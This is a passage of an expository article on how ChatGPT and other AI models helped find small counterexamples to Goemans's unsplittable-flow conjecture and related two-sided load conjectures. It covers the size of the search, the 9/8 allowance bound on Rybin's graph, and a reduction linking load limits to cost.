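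Three of Rybin's four prompts did little more than tell the model not to give up. In the same year, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, a related model, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, another old problem about graphs, and Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* attributes that success to the same kind of instruction. But persistence alone does not explain the last round of Rybin's conversation, in which the model used algebra to reduce a complicated choice of demands, flows and costs to three inequalities. This step did not depend on testing thousands of candidates.

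The opposite reading, that theory led the model to the counterexample, has less support. Such a theory would have to explain which graphs are worth trying, and neither partial result does.

Ge and colleagues consider the choice of graph much closer to brute force and the choice of numbers more analytical. The transcript contains the inequalities that support their view of the numbers. Their view of the graph has weaker support because it relies on what the model did before the graph appeared. The graph may have come from further trial and error, or from an idea that the transcript does not record.

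A later experiment gives some indirect evidence. In a new conversation, Ge and colleagues gave ChatGPT the problem statement and Rybin's counterexample, but none of their own theory. They asked for a counterexample on a graph that did not contain Rybin's, under a precise definition of containment. ChatGPT returned Rybin's network with one extra vertex, q. It replaced the arcs from s to terminals 1 and 2 with an arc from s to q and arcs from q to those two terminals. The demands, the flow and the costs of 58 and 60 stayed the same.

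This answer satisfied the wording of the request but contained no new idea. When the model did receive the theory, it found counterexamples on substantially different graphs. This suggests that the model had no general method of its own for finding suitable graphs, but the comparison involves very few runs, and a model that has just read one counterexample may be inclined to copy it. The original transcript is also limited, because it records one success and cannot show how often the same four prompts would fail.

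### How large the search was

Commenters on Rybin's LinkedIn announcement asked why nobody had found such a small example earlier. A person given the graph, demands, flow and costs can check the network by hand in a few minutes, but finding it requires getting all four right together.

Ge and colleagues first count the possible graphs. Seven vertices in a fixed order, with arcs that only lead forward, allow 21 possible arcs. Each can be present or absent, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, sets of arcs. Only eight of these are copies of Rybin's graph, one for each order of its vertices in which every arc leads forward. Without a fixed order, there are 2⁴² sets of arcs, more than four trillion.

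A determined programmer could probably have searched all two million graphs by computer, but would also have had to choose terminals, demands and a flow for each one, and nobody knew in advance that seven vertices would be enough. The number of graphs rises to 268 million with eight ordered vertices and 69 billion with nine.

Even on Rybin's graph, most choices of numbers do not work. Ge and colleagues calculate that only about one part in 1.2 million of the possible parameters gives a counterexample. This figure depends on what counts as possible and on how one measures it:

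- Only the three paid arcs have costs.
- The largest demand is 1, the other two lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and any terminal may have any of the three demands.
- Each free route carries any amount from zero up to the terminal's whole demand.
- The costs of sending the three whole demands along their paid routes add up to 1.
- Equal volumes in this space count equally, so the figure is the chance that a uniformly random choice succeeds.

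The calculation is sound, but it describes a very inefficient search. Much of the difficulty comes from guessing the costs. Even with Rybin's demands and flow, a random choice of costs would reveal the counterexample about once in 222 attempts. The model's test with weighted averages covers all costs at once, which avoids this problem. Leaving the costs out of the calculation raises the proportion from 1 in 1.2 million to about 1 in 2,500.

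Once the demands are fixed, linear programming can find the best flow directly, because the load conditions and the total share depend linearly on the amounts on the free routes. Only the demands have to be guessed, and about 1 in 23 choices of them allows a counterexample.

Anyone who had suspected this particular graph before July 2026 could also have found a counterexample quickly through an exhaustive search with small whole numbers. There are 157,464 ways to choose three demands from 1 to 9 and a whole-number amount for each free route, and an ordinary computer can test them all in minutes. Exactly one of them, with demands of 9, 7 and 9, can give a counterexample.

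### Searching without knowing whether there was anything to find

The figure of 1 in 1.2 million therefore explains why random experiments on the right graph would probably have found nothing, but not why nobody searched more cleverly. Ge and colleagues also point out that researchers did not know whether a counterexample existed, which seems at least as important a reason. Someone who tried a few graphs without finding one could not tell whether another graph would work or the conjecture was true. Each failed attempt looked like weak evidence for the conjecture, and the theorems for special cases also supported it.

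A conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane has a similar history. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how an OpenAI model disproved it. Mathematicians who examined the disproof noted that experts had put more effort into proving the conjecture than into refuting it. They thought that even the few who looked for a counterexample would have been unlikely to pursue such a long and tedious approach without some sign of success. That construction was difficult, but Rybin's network needs only small whole numbers and three comparisons of loads, so the lack of encouragement explains more about why it was missed than technical difficulty does.

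Ge and colleagues believe that someone using their method could have found a counterexample fairly quickly by working through small trees. This is easier to say in hindsight, since they developed the method after Rybin had shown that a counterexample existed. Their later runs from many other starting trees make the claim more credible, because they show that a researcher would not have needed to start with exactly the right tree. But the researcher would still have had to continue after the first few trees failed.

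Rybin wrote his prompts as though a counterexample certainly existed, and when the model returned partial results, he told it to continue. He had no proof that the search could succeed, but another attempt took him one sentence and about an hour and a half of waiting.

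## How much extra load is needed to keep the cost down

Rybin's network violates Goemans's conjecture by one unit of load. Increasing the allowance from 15 to 16 raises the limits on the shared arcs (s,u), (u,v) and (v,w) to 40, 30 and 25, so any two terminals can take their free routes together. The cheapest admissible routing then costs 30 instead of 60, which is below the flow's cost of 58. A smaller increase would not help, because each pair exceeds its limit under the allowance of 15 by exactly one unit.

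Needing 16 extra units instead of 15 would make little difference to a carrier, so in practice it matters more whether some slightly larger allowance works in every network. If the allowance is written as λD, an instance rules out a value of λ when every routing within that allowance costs more than the flow. Rybin's instance rules out every λ from 1 up to, but not including, 16/15 (about 1.067). Instances with other numbers on the same graph rule out larger values of λ.

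### The limit on Rybin's graph is 9/8

Ge and colleagues define admissible routings for any allowance λD, but they work out their exact conditions only for λ = 1. Their argument still holds for larger λ, because all it needs from the allowance is that no single demand exceeds it. A flow on Rybin's graph therefore rules out an allowance of λD, for suitable costs, exactly when

- d1 + d2 > a + b + λD,
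- d1 + d3 > a + b + c + λD,
- d2 + d3 > b + c + λD, and
- a/d1 + b/d2 + c/d3 > 1.

The paper doesn't give the largest value of λ, but a short calculation from these conditions does. A larger allowance raises all three load limits, so the three pairs stay in conflict only if the flow sends less along the free routes. It is best to reduce the amount b on terminal 2's free route, since b appears in all three load conditions. Reducing b by one unit offsets one extra unit of allowance on every shared arc.

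With Rybin's demands of 15, 10 and 15, the best flow for an allowance of D = 15 sends 5 units along each free route, and the shares add up to 7/6. Each extra unit of allowance reduces b by one unit and the total share by 1/10, so the total stays above 1 until the allowance has grown by 1⅔ units. These demands can therefore rule out any allowance below 16⅔, although Rybin's own flow works only up to 16. For example, with an allowance of 16.5, amounts of 5, 3.4 and 5 still satisfy all four conditions.

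The same reasoning works for other demands:

1. Let terminals 1 and 3 need D units each, and let terminal 2 need βD, with β between 1/2 and 1.
2. The best flow puts all three pairs exactly at their limits, which gives a = c = (1 − β)D and b = (2β − λ)D.
3. The total share is then 2(1 − β) + (2β − λ)/β = 4 − 2β − λ/β.
4. This is more than 1 exactly when λ < β(3 − 2β). In that case b can drop slightly, so that every pair exceeds its limit while the total share stays above 1.
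5. The expression β(3 − 2β) is largest at β = 3/4, where it equals 3/4 × 3/2 = 9/8.

Demands in the ratio 4:3:4 can therefore rule out every allowance below 9D/8. No other demands on this graph do better. If terminals 1 and 3 have unequal demands, the total share falls. Demands that allow no counterexample at an allowance of D allow none at a larger one, because a larger allowance only admits more routings. At λ = 9/8 the best total share is exactly 1, so the flow is an average of admissible routings, and an allowance of 9D/8 is always enough to keep the cost down on Rybin's graph.

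In a whole-number example, the demands are 80, 60 and 80, and the flow sends 20, 31 and 20 units along the free routes. The paid arcs have unit costs of 3, 4 and 3, and the allowance is 88, which is 1.1 times D.

| Arc | Fractional load | Limit | Conflicting terminals | Load if both take free routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s,u) | 20 + 31 + 80 = 131 | 219 | 1 and 2 | 220 |
| (u,v) | 20 + 31 + 20 = 71 | 159 | 1 and 3 | 160 |
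| (v,w) | 31 + 20 = 51 | 139 | 2 and 3 | 140 |

Sending a terminal's whole demand along its paid route costs 240 for each terminal. Every admissible routing uses at least two paid routes, so it costs at least 480, while the flow costs 60 × 3 + 29 × 4 + 60 × 3 = 476. With an allowance of 89, any two terminals can use their free routes together, and the cost falls to 240. Multiplying the demands by ten allows finer adjustments. Demands of 800, 600 and 800, with 200, 301 and 200 units on the free routes, rule out an allowance of 898, or 1.1225 times D.

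The price of keeping shipments whole also shrinks as the allowance grows. If the three paid routes cost the same for a whole demand, the total share can approach 4 − 2√(2λ) but never reach it, which bounds the extra cost as follows:

| Allowance | Best demand of terminal 2 | Cheapest admissible routing costs more than the flow by less than |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.707 D | 9.4% |
| 1.05 D | 0.725 D | 5.4% |
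| 1.1 D | 0.742 D | 1.7% |
| 1.125 D | 0.75 D | no extra cost |

On this graph, a carrier could avoid the extra cost by accepting an overload one eighth larger than Goemans had proposed. The graph therefore does little to reduce the conjecture's practical value, though other graphs might require a larger overload.

### Counterexamples on other graphs

Ge and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Pro their theory and asked for a counterexample on a "genuinely different topology". After about 75 minutes, it returned a network with four terminals. The fourth terminal contributes to the counterexample, but removing it leaves Rybin's graph with one unnecessary vertex added. They then started a new conversation with a precise condition excluding graphs that contain Rybin's, and after about 50 minutes the model returned a different network with nine vertices.

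Its free routes follow a chain from s through u, v, w and x. Each terminal has one free arc and one paid arc from the chain:

| Terminal | Demand | Free arc starts at | Paid arc starts at | Units on the free route | Units on the paid route | Unit cost of the paid arc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 13 | w | u | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| t2 | 12 | v | u | 11 | 1 | 65 |
| t3 | 10 | x | s | 7 | 3 | 78 |
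| t4 | 13 | x | v | 2 | 11 | 60 |

Sending a terminal's whole demand along its paid route costs 780, and the flow costs 600 + 65 + 234 + 660 = 1,559. Three combinations of free routes each exceed a load limit by one unit. Once we subtract the loads that are the same for every choice of routes, arc (u,v) has room for 34 units, but the free routes of terminals 1, 2 and 3 would put 35 on it. Arc (v,w) has room for 25, but the free routes of terminals 1 and 4 would put 26 on it. Arc (w,x) has room for 22, but the free routes of terminals 3 and 4 would put 23 on it.

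Any three of the four terminals include one of these forbidden combinations, so at most two can take their free routes. At least two must take routes that cost 780 each, so every admissible routing costs at least 1,560, one more than the flow. The flow costs less because the shares of the four demands it sends along free routes add up to 1561/780, just over 2.

The only conflicting pairs of terminals in this network are 1 with 4 and 3 with 4, so it has no triangle of conflicts. Any two of terminals 1, 2 and 3 can take their free routes together, but all three cannot. The flow's shares satisfy the constraints from both conflicts with slack. The flow lies outside the conflict polytope because at most two of the four terminals can take their free routes at once. The graph also cannot contain Rybin's, because its source has two outgoing arcs and Rybin's has three, and deleting parts of the graph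 or removing superfluous vertices never gives the source more arcs.

A repeat of the same search produced a network with five terminals, at most two of which can take their free routes. Without the theory, the model only added a vertex to Rybin's network. But the theory alone did not guarantee a new graph, since the first run with the theory also kept Rybin's graph as a core until the stricter prompt excluded it.

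None of these instances rules out a larger multiple of D than demands in the ratio 4:3:4 do on Rybin's graph. Their published loads show how much allowance each one needs before a routing costs no more than the flow:

| Instance | D | Allowance needed | Multiple of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybin's network | 15 | 16 | 1.067 |
| Rybin's graph with demands 9, 7, 9 | 9 | 10 | 1.111 |
| Rybin's graph with demands 80, 60, 80 | 80 | 89 | 1.113 |
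| Four terminals, containing Rybin's graph | 9 | 10 | 1.111 |
| Four terminals on a chain | 13 | 14 | 1.077 |
| Five terminals | 24 | 25 | 1.042 |

This comparison is weak evidence about how large an allowance the new graphs could require with other numbers. The prompts specified only a gap in cost at an allowance of D, so the model was not directed to look for instances where the gap remains at a larger allowance.

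The broadest search had the same limitation. Ge and colleagues asked the model to fix a tree of free routes first, then add one paid arc for each terminal and choose the numbers. The trees had three to five terminals and at most twelve vertices. In about an hour, the model listed 10,045 ways to choose a tree and the starting points of its paid arcs. It sorted them into 572 types by which terminals' choices affect the load on each arc. Networks of the same type have the same conflicts for given demands and flows, so the same numbers work for all of them.

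The model found counterexamples for 326 types, which cover 2,535 networks and 94 different tree shapes. Three of these shapes have three terminals, 24 have four and 67 have five. A separate program checked all 77,584 routings in exact arithmetic and found no error. The true totals may be higher because the search for suitable numbers was not exhaustive.

Counterexamples to Goemans's conjecture are therefore common among small networks. With three terminals, however, only one of the five types produced any. Rybin's graph is of that type, so the limit of 9/8 applies to all six networks of the type. Nobody has published a corresponding limit for the types with four or five terminals.

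### Arbitrary conflicts and the odd rings

More complicated patterns of conflict are one possible way to rule out larger allowances. Afrasyab's construction can forbid any list of groups of two or more terminals from taking their free routes together. With all demands equal to 1, a forbidden group puts 2 units on an arc that carries at most 0.75 in the flow, so the group stays forbidden for every allowance below 1.25D. The network stays fairly small because its size grows in proportion to the number of terminals plus the total size of the forbidden groups.

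Conflicts do not refute anything without suitable arc costs. Afrasyab found such costs for rings that have an odd number of terminals and in which neighbours conflict, but only for allowances below D.

His ring of five shows how a counterexample can fail when the allowance is D. It has five terminals in the ring and five auxiliary terminals that create the conflicts. The flow costs 905/102, or about 8.87. With an allowance of 7/12 of D, every admissible routing costs slightly more than the flow. But once the allowance reaches 79/120 of D, about 0.66, each auxiliary terminal can take a hybrid path that follows part of a ring terminal's free route and costs nothing. If all the auxiliary terminals take these paths and the five ring terminals take their paid routes, the total cost is only 5.

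For a ring of three, the construction can rule out any allowance below 3/4 of D. The bound is 2/3 of D for a ring of five and falls towards 1/2 for longer rings. Afrasyab points out that this family is not a stronger refutation than Rybin's. The networks that Dinitz, Garg and Goemans described in 1999 had already ruled out every allowance below D, even when costs are ignored. Afrasyab's result leaves open whether a different construction could combine such conflicts with suitable costs above D.

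### Limits in both directions

So far the allowance has limited only how much an arc's load may rise. The Morell-Skutella conjecture, which concerns networks without directed cycles, limits both the rise and the fall to D.

Morell and Skutella proved that a routing meeting the lower limit always exists, as the 1999 theorem shows for the upper limit. For both limits together, with arbitrary demands, they proved only that some routing keeps the load on every arc a between x(a)/2 − D and 2x(a) + D, which allows large changes on busy arcs.

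Their stronger version, which adds the cost condition, includes Goemans's conjecture, so Rybin's network refutes it too. Bérczi and colleagues disproved the version without costs a few weeks later, in August 2026, with a family of networks, one for each whole number k from 4 up.

For k = 4, the largest demand is 32, and every unsplittable routing changes the load on some arc by at least 33. The network contains four identical parts, or gadgets. Each has a left path and a right path from the source, and three terminals of its own, which need 32, 22 and 32 units. Five further terminals, the central ones, need 32 units each and can use any of the eight paths. The proof assumes that a routing changes every load by at most 32 and derives a contradiction:

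1. The flow spreads the central terminals' 160 units evenly, with 20 on each path. Two central terminals on the same path would put 64 units on an arc that carries 20 in the flow, a change of 44. So each path serves at most one central terminal.
2. There are five central terminals and only four gadgets. Some gadget therefore serves two of them, one on its left path and one on its right.
3. In that gadget, the terminal that needs 22 units must also go left or right. The gadget is symmetric, so suppose it goes left. If the terminal to its right, which needs 32, went left as well, an arc there would carry 32 + 22 + 32 = 86 units instead of 53. That terminal must therefore go right.
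4. Another arc on the right carries 33 units in the flow. It would now be empty unless the gadget's remaining terminal used it, so that terminal must go right too.
5. An arc on the right then carries 3 × 32 = 96 units instead of 63.

The last step changes a load by 33, which contradicts the assumption. The lower limit matters only in step 4, where an arc would otherwise lose all 33 of its units. Without it, the remaining terminal could go left, and the 1999 theorem guarantees that some admissible routing exists.

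For general k, the network has k gadgets and k + 1 central terminals. The largest demand, D, is 8k, and the unavoidable change is at least 9k − 3, or (9/8 − 3/(8k))D. As k grows, the coefficient of D approaches 9/8. The calculation on Rybin's graph gave the same fraction, but it concerns only costs and an upper limit, and no published argument connects the two results.

Bérczi and colleagues also refute a narrower conjecture, known as weighted carpooling. It concerns a list of jobs in a fixed order, each with a weight and a set of permitted machines, and a fractional plan that divides jobs among machines. The conjecture is that each job can be assigned whole to one permitted machine so that, at every point in the list, each machine's total weight so far differs from the plan by at most the largest job weight. This is a special case of the Morell-Skutella conjecture in which each machine becomes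 a chain of arcs. The smallest counterexample in their family has 13 machines and 24 jobs. Its largest weight is 43, but in every assignment some machine's total differs from the plan by at least 44. In larger versions, the ratio of this difference to the largest weight approaches 11/10.

AI found these counterexamples, as it did Rybin's network. Bérczi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Pro and Opus 5, then simplified and checked the results.

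### From two-sided limits to a limit on cost

The two-sided conjecture mattered for Goemans's conjecture because of a reduction that Swamy and colleagues published in October 2025. Suppose that, ignoring cost, one can always find an unsplittable routing in networks without directed cycles that changes every load by at most CD, for some constant C. Then one can also find a routing that costs no more than the flow and changes every load by at most 2CD.

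Given a flow x, the method first finds the cheapest fractional flow x′ whose loads are all within CD of those of x. It then deletes the arcs that x′ does not use and rounds x′ to an unsplittable routing z, ignoring costs. The loads of z are within CD of those of x′, and therefore within 2CD of those of x.

It is less obvious why z costs no more than x, because the second step ignores costs altogether. The proof uses the fact that x′ is as cheap as possible:

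1. Start at x′ and move a tiny step directly away from z, to x′ + ε(x′ − z). This is still a valid flow, since z uses only arcs that carry flow in x′. Its loads may lie slightly too far from x, by up to (1 + ε)CD.
2. Average this flow with x, with weights 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). This brings every load back to within CD of x.
3. The result equals x′ plus a small positive multiple of x − z. If z cost more than x, the result would be cheaper than x′, which is impossible.

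In Rybin's network with C = 1, the cheapest flow within 15 units of his on every arc costs 22. One such flow sends 14, 10 and 5 units along the free routes. This leaves terminal 2's paid arc empty, so the rounding must keep that terminal on its free route. Terminals 1 and 3 cannot both take their paid routes, because the load on (u,v) would fall from 29 to 10. Every routing the rounding may return therefore has at most one paid route and costs at most 30, while the original flow costs 58. These routings exceed the old allowance of 15 units but stay within 30 units.

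The reduction needs limits in both directions. With the 1999 theorem alone, the first step would have to let x′ put any amount of extra load on a low-cost arc, and the final routing could overload that arc without limit.

When Swamy and colleagues wrote their paper, a proof of the Morell-Skutella conjecture would have given C = 1 and therefore an allowance of 2D with costs. The counterexamples have since shown that C must be at least 9/8 for general networks, so the reduction cannot give an allowance below 9D/4 for all networks. Bérczi and colleagues ask whether a two-sided bound of 2D holds. If it does, the reduction gives an allowance of 4D with costs.

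The reduction remains valid and is useful wherever a two-sided bound is known. In planar networks without directed cycles, C = 1 is a theorem, so the reduction gives a second proof that 2D suffices with costs. It also works for ring loading, the problem with many sources on a ring, where Däubel's allowance of 1.3D without costs becomes 2.6D with costs.

### No multiple of D is proved for all networks

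Nobody has proved that allowing some fixed multiple of D in extra load is enough to keep the cost down in every network. The strongest general guarantee with costs is still Skutella's, which limits the new load on each arc to twice the old load plus D. This allows up to 2D of extra load on an arc that carried at most D, and up to 101D on one that carried 100D.

The calculation on Rybin's graph rules out every multiple below 9/8, and no published counterexample to Goemans's conjecture rules out 9/8 or any larger multiple. Rybin's graph is planar and has no directed cycles, so the smallest sufficient multiple for networks of that kind lies between 9/8 and 2. For networks in general, 9/8 is still a lower bound, but no upper bound is known.

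A two-sided bound with some constant C would settle the general question through the reduction, but it may be much harder to prove than a bound with costs. It would also solve an open scheduling problem. In that problem, jobs arrive over time, each job can run only on certain machines, and the aim is to minimise the longest time between a job's arrival and its completion. Traub and colleagues note that any constant C would give a schedule within a constant factor of the best possible. The best factor that Bérczi and colleagues report grows in proportion to √(log n), where n is the number of jobs.

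One approach to proving a constant bound for that scheduling problem has already failed. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (Hollom, 2026) describes how AI helped prove the Komlós conjecture, which says that one can choose plus and minus signs for any list of vectors of length at most 1 so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant. A stronger version, which also bounds every partial sum, would have implied the scheduling bound, but Kintali proved that it is false for every constant. The scheduling problem involves a more restricted kind of vector, so it may still have a constant bound.
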